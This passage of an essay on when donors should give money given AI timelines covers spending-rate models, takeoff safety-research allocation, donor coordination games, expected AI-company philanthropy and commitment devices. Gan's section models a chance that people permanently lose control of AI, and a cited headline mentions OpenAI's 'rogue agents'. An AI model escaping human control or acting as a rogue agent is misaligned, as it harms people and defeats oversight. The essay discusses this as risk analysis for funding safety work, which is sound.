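The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook says he thought about each of his estimates for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". The model's donor starts with $4 billion, which grows by 20% a year at first and eventually by 8.5%. The 20% rate, an important input, went out of date almost immediately. It came from an estimate that the wealth of people in effective altruism had grown from $10 billion in 2015 to $32.3 billion in 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune accounted for $17 billion of the 2022 figure, and his exchange FTX collapsed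 a few weeks after Cook and Corlouer published. Without his money, growth had been about 6% a year. When they tried 5% growth, the recommended spending rate fell but was still higher than the field's actual rate.

In November 2022 Cook added a version that draws nearly all the inputs at random from plausible ranges and looks for a simple plan that does well on average. The best fixed rate was 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year before then and 6% after. This weakens the case for a dramatic increase. The table's 4% baseline is already within the range of best fixed rates, so the large gains go mostly to donors who know which cell of the table describes their situation. However, the random version used few samples. It also lets the donor spend some money at the last minute after a clear warning, and Cook expected the best rates to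 be higher without this option.

In the main model, such a warning raised the total by 36% if the donor could spend a tenth of their money in the last six months, and by 56% if they could spend a fifth in the last year. But an early reader noticed that the value of last-minute spending depended on whether the model counted money in dollars or millions of dollars, which should make no difference. The reader thought mistakes like this made the numerical conclusions unreliable. Cook replied that the main results assume no warning, so this error doesn't affect them.

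Others doubted that the field could usefully spend so much. In the model, projects never run out, and each is slightly worse than the last. If donors had already paid for everything worth doing, or if lavish spending would damage the field's reputation, spending 30% a year could do harm.

Cook and Corlouer also tried a model of people's effort, in which a community can build up its skills, trust and numbers, or use them up on work that helps immediately but soon goes out of date. If the median date for AGI is 2040 or 2050, the community should use up no more than about 3% of its capacity a year. If the median is 2030, it should use up 5–10%. Most of the immediate work comes after the single most likely date for AGI, because capacity grows faster than the chance of arrival falls. One reader found this odd enough to wonder whether it counted against the model.

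The timelines are now out of date. Metaculus gave a median of 2040 in October 2022, and the shortest case in the main table was a median of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is now closest to the bottom row, while Lifland and colleagues expect AI to move faster than even the top row assumes. Donors can't take a spending rate directly from the table, because the field has also gained money, people and results since 2022. The table is more useful for showing that the median date matters more than almost anything else.

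*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook 2022) compared a forecast with a median of 2027 and one with a median of 2039. A donor who was nearly sure of the later date, and then correctly became nearly sure of the earlier one, gained about 40% by changing their spending schedule. The opposite correction gained about 20%. But changing one's confidence in either forecast by less than ten percentage points made almost no difference, and neither did moving from 40% to 60% for someone who began undecided. So a donor who is torn between the two forecasts can stop refining the estimate and start making grants, though one who is certain of either has more reason to check it.

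### Equal gifts until an unknown date

Dickens's newer model, in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (2026), avoids most of these inputs. He asks how much to give each year from his charitable fund, which may contain most of what he will ever donate. He assumes that his money won't matter after transformative AI arrives, an event he calls the singularity. Early gifts can have compounding effects, but later gifts benefit from better information. Since he doesn't know which advantage is larger, he would like to give the same amount every year until AI arrives.

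If he knew that AI would arrive in five years, he would give 20% of his starting wealth each year. If it would arrive in ten, he would give 10%. If both dates are equally likely, he divides the money in half and follows one plan with each half. He then gives 15% of his starting wealth a year for five years and, if AI hasn't arrived, 5% a year for the next five. In general, the gift in year T is the sum, over every possible arrival year t from T onwards, of

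(chance that AI arrives in year t) / t

With a median arrival date seven years away, this comes to about 20% of starting wealth in the first year and less in each later year. Dickens tried two probability distributions for the date and got similar results. He recommends redoing the calculation before each gift, because every year without AI changes the forecast.

The method is easy to use, but it assumes equal gifts rather than deriving them. It also leaves money unspent if AI comes early. In the example with two dates, a quarter of the fund remains if AI arrives after five years.

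Dickens left out investment returns. He generally assumes 5% a year after inflation, which would hardly change his results. A commenter, Oscar, objected because he thought it was reasonable to expect 50–100% a year from funds that bet on AI, given their past performance. Oscar argued that AI, robotics and chips might make up 3% of the world's capital today and nearly all of it after an intelligence explosion, which would multiply an investment in them about 30-fold in a decade. Dickens replied that investors can't assume a few exceptional years will continue. Everyone else can see the same record, so the price should already reflect it, and shares that do especially well for three to five years have tended to do worse than the market afterwards.

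The decision depends heavily on the expected return. A median arrival date seven years away corresponds to a constant chance of arrival of about 9.4% a year. Under the simple rule, a donor would spend at once if they expected a 5% return and wait if they expected 50%. Dickens is right that past returns are weak evidence. One of the funds Oscar named, Situational Awareness, sold its holdings to Citadel at a discount a few months later. The 30-fold estimate doesn't depend on past returns, but much of the gain would come during or after the intelligence explosion. Dickens assumes money would no longer be useful by then, so a donor who agrees should count only the growth they expect before the explosion.

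### Safety research early or late in the takeoff

The donor models treat the arrival of AGI as a single moment. If the change takes a year or two, people also have to decide whether to do safety research at the start or wait for stronger AI to help with it. The economist Gan (2026) models an 18-month takeoff in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. It starts with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with AI that beats top experts at nearly every cognitive task. In the example, going at full speed carries a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. Gan takes these figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and uses them to illustrate the model, not as estimates.

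Some of the danger comes from running the current AI, and it builds up every month. The rest comes from each step to a stronger AI. Safety research reduces all later danger by the same proportion, and a month of it at the usual level removes 8.3%. Gan asks when the developer should stop improving its AI for a while and continue only with safety research. The benefit of one such month is

m × A − w

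A is the total danger still ahead, measured so that the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−A), where e is the mathematical constant. The safety knowledge gained in a month is m, and the monthly danger from the AI already running is w.

At the start of the takeoff, A is 1.386, m is 0.086 and w is only 0.002, so a month of research has a net benefit of 0.117. Later, the AI becomes more dangerous to run, and less danger remains for new knowledge to reduce. The net benefit falls to zero by month 15.9, and after that another month of research does more harm than good.

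This makes early research look best, but stronger AI may make researchers more productive, and lessons from weak AI may stop applying as AI improves. Gan shows that a later research period is better than an earlier one of the same length exactly when the extra protection after the later date is greater than the protection lost between the two dates plus any increase in danger during the research period.

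The table applies this to a 12-month research period in which the developer also moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety.

| Productivity of safety research at the end of the takeoff | Knowledge from the start that still applies at the end | Best month to begin | Risk if research begins at once | Risk if it begins in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
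| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting makes a clear difference only when research becomes more productive and early knowledge also loses its value. Even then, starting at once lowers the risk by 45 percentage points, and waiting nine months lowers it by only three more. Someone who is unsure about productivity therefore loses little by starting early. The comparison covers a single block of research followed by the same development path, so it doesn't rule out doing some research early and some late.

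A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), models a developer that never stops improving its AI. The developer normally uses 50% of its computing power for that improvement, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers, but it can cut service by a fixed total amount to do more safety research. Keeping the safety share at 14.8% throughout lowers the risk from 75% to 57.7%. Starting with more than a third of computing power on safety and returning to 5% halfway through the AI's improvement lowers the risk to 51.0%, with the same total loss of service.

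Early research is better here partly because it protects against more of the danger. Customers also lose less from giving up a given share of computing power at the start, because computing power doubles every six months and AI keeps improving. Gan calculates that the developer should move safety research later, relative to serving customers, only if research productivity rises by more than 5.5% a month and more than 3.16-fold over the takeoff. Meeting both conditions may not be enough. A rough calculation from the scenario's figures suggests that a tenfold rise, which meets both, would still not justify the change.

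The result assumes that how fast the developer learns depends on the share of its computing power that goes to safety, not on the amount. If research also speeds up as the developer gets more computers, starting early loses some of its cost advantage, but it still protects against more of the danger than starting later.

These papers give donors a reason not to save everything for the last months of the transition, even if AI will be a better researcher by then. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger comes in the final three months, and research can reduce it only if the results are ready by then. Donors who want to buy AI labour should be able to pay for it as soon as it becomes useful, which may be well before it is at its best.

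### What changes the spending rate

Staleness and the value of money after AGI can both enter the simple rule. Let d be the share of its value that research loses in a year, and w the good that a dollar does after AGI compared with before. Research that a donor pays for now is fully useful if AGI arrives within the year, and keeps 1 − d of its value if AGI comes later. Waiting a year then helps when

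(1 − h) × (1 + r + d) + h × (1 + r) × w > 1

The table shows the hazard below which waiting helps.

| Assumption | 7% return | 50% return |
|---|---|---|
| Research lasts, money is useless after AGI | 6.5% | 33% |
| Research loses 3% a year | 9.1% | 35% |
| Research loses 22% a year | 22% | 42% |
| Research lasts, a dollar does half as much good after AGI | 13% | 67% |

A study of one company's current AI model may be worth very little in two years, so there is more reason to delay it than to delay work on a lasting method. But losing value quickly isn't always a reason to wait. In one of Cook and Corlouer's cases, influence is essential and fades fast, and the optimal plan in their model is to spend heavily at once, even with a median AGI date of 2050. The donor probably can't afford to stay influential for 28 years, so their best hope is to be ready in case AGI comes early.

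Good opportunities may also disappear. *We need unhobbled donors* (2026), a post calling for faster and bolder giving, argues that "a dollar deployed in 2026" can achieve things that a dollar in 2028 can't, partly because political opportunities are closing. If the good that a dollar can do falls by 20% a year, a 50% investment return increases the good the money can do by only 20%, and waiting helps only if the hazard is below 17%.

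A higher chance of AGI is a reason to spend sooner if the value of money after AGI (w) is below 1, and a reason to wait if it is above 1. MacAskill expects money to do more good during the intelligence explosion than before it, so he doesn't see early AGI as a reason to spend quickly. His figure for a large donor is 5% of the budget before the end of 2029, or less than 2% a year. *Contra MacAskill on saving money* recommends 30–50%, or roughly 10–16% a year.

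If returns are high, waiting can be better even when money is much less useful after AGI. With a 35% hazard and a 7% return, a donor whose research would last should wait if a dollar after AGI does at least 81% as much good as one today. With a 50% return, that threshold falls to 5%. A donor who expects both early AGI and very high returns should therefore spend now only if they are confident that their money will be almost useless after AGI, or if each extra dollar would do much less good when they eventually spent it.

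## How other people's choices change the answer

Unlike the single donor in Cook and Corlouer's model, real donors usually share a cause with others, and each can put off giving in the hope that someone else will pay.

### When donors wait for each other

Two donors, A and B, both want a project that costs 6. If either funds it now, it is worth 10 to each of them. If both fund it now, they split the cost. If neither does, they split the cost a year later, when the project is worth only 8 to each. The table gives A's gain first, then B's.

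| | B funds now | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A funds now | 7, 7 | 4, 10 |
| A waits | 10, 4 | 5, 5 |

Whatever B does, A gains more by waiting, and the same is true for B. So both wait, which economists call free-riding, and end up with 5 each, although each would have had 7 if both had paid at once.

A deadline changes the payoffs but doesn't guarantee that the work gets done. If the project has to start now to finish before AGI, the bottom-right cell becomes 0, 0. Each donor would then rather pay alone than see the project fail, but would still prefer the other to pay. If neither knows what the other will do, in the symmetric equilibrium each funds the project with a probability of four in seven, which leaves an 18% chance that neither does. Either donor could remove this risk by announcing a decision first, though whoever announces "I won't pay" gets the better deal.

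Sometimes B can't pay now, for instance because B's wealth is in shares that B isn't yet allowed to sell. Then only the right-hand column matters. A should fund the whole project at once if a year's delay would destroy more than 30% of its value. Otherwise, A should wait and share the cost with B.

Uncertainty gives donors another reason to delay, since they can't take a gift back, but it doesn't necessarily make free-riding worse. *Continuous-Time Public Good Contribution under Uncertainty* (2013) presents a case with identical contributors in which uncertainty and irreversibility don't change the degree of free-riding.

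### Patient and impatient donors

Donors to the same cause may also differ in how much they care about the future. In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, Trammell (2021) models donors who each have a fixed sum to spend on a shared cause and invest whatever they haven't spent. Each cares about total spending on the cause, whoever it comes from, and each extra dollar spent at any one time does less good than the last. The donors differ only in their discount rates, meaning how much less they value good done a year later.

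In the simplest models, the patient donor should invest everything at first and let the impatient donor pay for the early years, even if the two differ only slightly in patience. If the patient donor gave now, they would only add to spending they already consider too fast. If they save, their money will grow and can pay for the later years, when the impatient donor's money has run out.

A discount rate can also stand for a belief about AI. Take two donors who think money will be useless after AGI. One puts the arrival hazard at 20% a year and the other at 5%. If each doubling of spending adds the same amount of good, each of them alone would spend at a yearly rate equal to their hazard. Let a be the higher rate, b the lower, and k the impatient donor's money divided by the patient donor's. If the impatient donor sticks to the 20% plan, the patient one should hold everything for

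ln(k × (a/b − 1)) / a years

or give at once if this is negative. If the impatient donor also takes the other's plan into account, the wait becomes

ln(1 + k × a/b) / a years

| Patient donor's money compared with the impatient donor's | Wait if the impatient donor keeps to the 20% plan | Wait if the impatient donor adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 17.0 years | 18.6 years |
| Equal | 5.5 years | 8.0 years |
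| Three times | None | 4.2 years |
| Ten times | None | 1.7 years |

The patient donor waits longer when the impatient donor adjusts, because the impatient donor can spend everything early and leave the later years to the patient one. If the two have equal funds, the impatient donor starts by spending at a rate of 25% a year instead of 20% and has nothing left after eight years. Trammell calls this a first-mover advantage. When donors fix their plans in advance, both do worse than they would under a schedule they could have agreed on. If they can keep responding to each other, some outcomes avoid this waste.

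Trammell also finds that small donors gain the most from patience. As a patient donor's share of the money approaches zero, the gain from following their own schedule instead of spending at a less patient rate typically grows without limit. He considers patient donors who invest for centuries, until they own a substantial share of the world's wealth. MacAskill and Davidson reach the opposite view of small donors because they consider who can buy AI labour rather than whose money runs out first.

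For people who expect AGI, this advice has a serious weakness. The two donors in the example can't both be right about the hazard. If it is 20%, a patient donor who waits five and a half years has a 67% chance of seeing AGI arrive before spending anything. The model also fixes everyone's money at the start, so the years with the least funding come last. If a lot of new money is coming, the least-funded years are the current ones, and even a very patient donor may do more good by giving early.

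### The money coming from AI companies

Anthropic listed in November at $83 a share, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes the resulting charitable money, which comes from several groups with different restrictions.

| Source | Approximate value | When it can move |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, 5% of the company | $74 billion | No timetable yet for giving it away |
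| Shares pledged by employees | $23 billion | Most holders can't sell for up to 180 days |
| Anthropic's match on those pledges | $53 billion | Follows the employees' gifts |
| Founders' pledges, 80% of their shares | $112 billion | Up to 365 days, with part released after about 180 |

The values were calculated at share prices between $83 and $95, so they are only roughly comparable. The founders' pledges are the least certain, because Anthropic's filing calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and leaves their timing and recipients open.

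The restrictions on selling end in stages. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that holders may sell about 1.6 billion shares by 2 February, starting with 315 million on the first day of trading. But many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Even then, much of the money may go first into donor-advised funds, which let donors recommend grants later and have no yearly minimum payout.

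Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May that AI wealth could add at least $37 billion a year to American philanthropy, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. She counted about $370 billion held by the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees, and assumed they would give away 10% a year. At 5%, the figure would be $18.5 billion. If valuations doubled and donors gave faster, it could approach $100 billion. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* calls 10% plausible but warns that the size of the fortunes and the rate of giving are highly uncertain.

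Only part of this would go to AI safety. *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a model of the expected inflow, estimates $6.84 billion a year for strictly defined safety work and projects a jump in available money in 2028. Stein-Perlman puts present spending at about $1 billion, so even this much smaller figure would multiply the field's budget several times.

There is also good reason to doubt that the founders will keep their pledges. Hughes-Smith (2026), in *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?*, wouldn't rely on the estimates, given the poor record of the Giving Pledge, a public promise by billionaires to give away most of their wealth. But the founders have less reason than most to keep their shares. According to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, a founder can give away 98% of their stake and still help decide how the founders'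 controlling votes are cast.

### Whether to give before it arrives

A year before the listing, Jeff Kaufman, who runs a project to detect new pandemics, was deciding whether to give more than his usual half of his income. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025), he imagines that other donors will give his favourite charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year. He has $200,000. If he gives it all now instead of half now and half later, the second $100,000 raises this year's funding by 9%, whereas it would raise next year's by only 1%. Organisations also take time to grow, so a charity that expands now can make better use of the $10 million. Kaufman and his wife drew on their savings to give 81% of their income in 2025.

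If each doubling of the charity's budget adds the same amount of good, the last dollar of Kaufman's $200,000 does about eight times as much good this year as it would next year. He acknowledges that the new money might never come. If the charity would otherwise get $1 million again next year, giving everything now is still right as long as the chance of it getting $10 million is above about 19%.

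A donor's early gift may replace someone else's, though. As one reader of Kaufman's post pointed out, the largest funders should already have moved money from years when it does little good to years when it does more. If they had done this perfectly, a small donor would do no extra good by giving early.

They have done some of it. In July, Coefficient Giving, which mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommended health charities from $175 million to $1 billion. It says it wants to spend more now largely because it expects much more funding for global health later, and thinks spreading the spending out does more good than a later spike. GiveWell has also lowered its minimum standard for grants from eight times its benchmark to six. The weakest grants it makes now therefore do about three quarters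 as much good per dollar as the weakest did before, so early money for global health is already less scarce than Kaufman's example assumes.

Replacement by a large funder weakens the case for giving early but does not by itself reverse it. Suppose that for every dollar Kaufman gives now, a large funder gives the charity 90 cents less this year and 90 cents more next year. Kaufman's dollar still does about 1.9 times as much good as one given later, so waiting is better only if Kaufman's investments would grow enough to make up the difference. If the funder offsets the whole dollar, giving now and giving later do equal good before investment returns, and waiting is better only if Kaufman's investments would grow faster than the funder's.

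If a large funder already pays for everything above some standard, a small gift mostly makes the funder's money last slightly longer. *Some takes on patient philanthropy* finds that holding money back would matter little in such a case, unless an outstanding opportunity appeared just after the funder ran out of money.

Other gifts are hard to replace at any date. The post that called for "unhobbled" donors gives several examples. METR can't take money from the OpenAI Foundation and remain a credible judge of OpenAI, so it needs independent donors. American law limits a direct gift to a political campaign to $7,000 per donor, so a thousand small donors are more useful than one rich donor. New foundations will also start by choosing among existing organisations, so someone who pays for a new group's first year may determine whether a foundation can expand that group in its third year.

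For small donors, this is a better reason to give early than the size of the coming fortunes. In Manifund's example, a donor's money grows tenfold, but so does everyone else's. This shows why the donor's later money may matter less, but not which early gifts matter. A grant to a new evaluator that AI companies can't fund passes both tests, while topping up a charity that Coefficient Giving has just fully funded for the year probably passes neither.

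### When a rival may get there first

When somebody else acts first, a donor benefits but a firm may lose its market. Economists analyse this risk with pre-emption models. The standard example is Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole's 1985 model of technology adoption.

Suppose a product costs 200 to build today and AI halves this cost every year. The first firm to launch gets a prize worth 100 on launch day, and firms discount the future at 10% a year. A firm with no rivals should wait four years, until the cost has fallen to about 13. This plan is worth 59 today.

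The incentive to wait changes if the firm has an identical rival and the second to launch gets nothing. If one firm plans to launch after four years, the other can take the whole prize by launching a day earlier, and the first can respond by launching a day before that. Neither has a reason to stop until launching earns no profit, which happens after one year, when the cost is 100. Competition eliminates the entire value of waiting, much as Maresca's households gain nothing from saving in competition with each other.

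The race is less intense if the second firm also earns something. Each firm then wants to go first only while being first is worth more than being second.

| Prize for the second firm | First launch | Value to each firm today |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 years | 0 |
| 50 | 1.5 years | 27 |
| 80 | 2.2 years | 45 |
| 100 | 4.0 years | 59 |

Whether to wait depends mainly on how much a latecomer loses, which varies a great deal. A company may keep customers who have years of records in its software even after a rival releases a better product. A hospital that adopts an AI scheduling system two years after its neighbour probably loses only two years of savings. In research, the first group to publish gets most of the credit, but a second study that confirms the result is still useful. A scientist who cares more about the answer than the credit can therefore wait longer than one who needs the paper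 to get a job.

Firms can also overestimate the prize for being first. If better AI lets a newcomer copy the product cheaply in year three, the leader may have paid 100 for a prize worth only 30. With a prize of 30, a firm should wait the 2.7 years it takes for the cost to fall to 30, even if losing the race would leave it with nothing. The AI progress that makes waiting attractive often makes an early lead less secure too, so fear of rivals justifies less haste than the first row of the table suggests.

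### Deals that depend on not knowing

Keeping options open is valuable because it lets people learn more before deciding. But waiting to learn more removes the chance to make agreements that, as Moorhouse argues, are possible only while nobody knows who will gain from AI.

Suppose AI will bring a gain of 100 to either country A or country B, with equal chances. Each country values money by the square root of the amount, so four times as much money is worth only twice as much to it. Without a deal, each has a half chance of 100, which it values the same as a certain 25. Both would agree now to take 50 each, but once one country knows it has won, it has no selfish reason to give up half.

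Partial knowledge also reduces what there is to bargain over.

| Chance that A wins | Least A would accept | Least B would accept | Left to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 70% | 49 | 9 | 42 |
| 90% | 81 | 1 | 18 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Both sides will accept an even split until one side's chance of winning reaches about 71%. Above that, they can still make a deal, but the favourite will want more than half. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described the general effect in 1971. News that arrives before people have insured themselves can leave everybody worse off, because nobody can insure against something that has already happened.

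The countries also have to accept that they don't know who will win. If each believes it has an 80% chance of winning, each demands at least 64, and no division of 100 will satisfy both. Rival governments and companies may well be this confident, which would make such deals rarer than we would expect from the arithmetic.

The harder problem is enforcement, since both sides know when they sign that the winner could break its promise. A deal is more credible if the parties exchange something immediately. For example, two AI companies could swap shares today, so that each owns part of the other's gain. They would have to do this before the result was clear, even though they would be better informed if they waited a year.

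### Agreements with a later self

Someone who saves money to give away in ten years is relying on their future self to give it. A reader of Kaufman's post expected many newly rich Anthropic employees to become more selfish and find reasons to keep money they once meant to give. Apart from Moskovitz, the reader knew of surprisingly few people under 40 who had given away millions after a windfall. In an Associated Press story carried by AsiaOne, the historian Benjamin Soskis said that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe".

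With a 5% chance of value drift each year, a plan to give has a 60% chance of surviving ten years. The money has to earn about 5.3% a year to make up for that risk.

Some changes of mind are improvements. A donor who stops funding a charity after a trial shows that its programme fails hasn't drifted from their values, and a commitment device that prevented the change would do harm. The aim is to commit the donor to a purpose while leaving the methods open, which is difficult to write into a legal document.

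A public pledge is the weakest way to commit, since a donor can withdraw it with only some embarrassment. A donor-advised fund is stronger because the donor can't take the money back to spend on themselves, but they can still put off recommending grants indefinitely. MacAskill and Davidson propose an independent foundation with a constitution, which goes further because the donor also gives up control. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* mentions an existing alternative, the charity Founders Pledge's fund for long-term giving, and warns that such arrangements have their own risks.

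Donors who bind their money to rules risk getting the rules wrong. Suppose an independent foundation can't change course easily, so each dollar in it does 25% less good than a dollar the donor still controls. If the donor has a 5% chance each year of drifting from the plan, the plan has a 60% chance of surviving ten years. Binding the money is then better, because it keeps 75% of the value. Over five years binding is slightly worse, because the plan has a 77% chance of surviving without it. People who expect AGI soon therefore have less need to bind themselves, as long as they will actually spend the money when AGI arrives. Trustees can also drift, or grow attached to the foundation and avoid spending the money that keeps it going.

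The law may also limit the delay. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets a year, whereas MacAskill suggests a rate below 2% for a large donor. In Trammell's model, minimum payouts can greatly reduce what patient donors achieve. *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* reports the philosopher David Thorstad's view that most Western democracies make patient philanthropy illegal. That seems too strong for the United States, where donor-advised funds have no minimum payout.

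The legal scholar Brian Galle sees the opposite danger, that foundations spend too slowly. American foundations and similar bodies hold about $1 trillion, and he blames their slow spending mostly on contracts that limit how fast they can pay out. Donors usually get the full tax deduction at the start, so the public pays for the gift years before anyone benefits. A contract that stops a donor from later spending the money on themselves could also stop trustees from spending it in the last year before AGI. To avoid this, a donor could permanently ban private use but let the trustees spend everything at once if an agreed warning sign appears.
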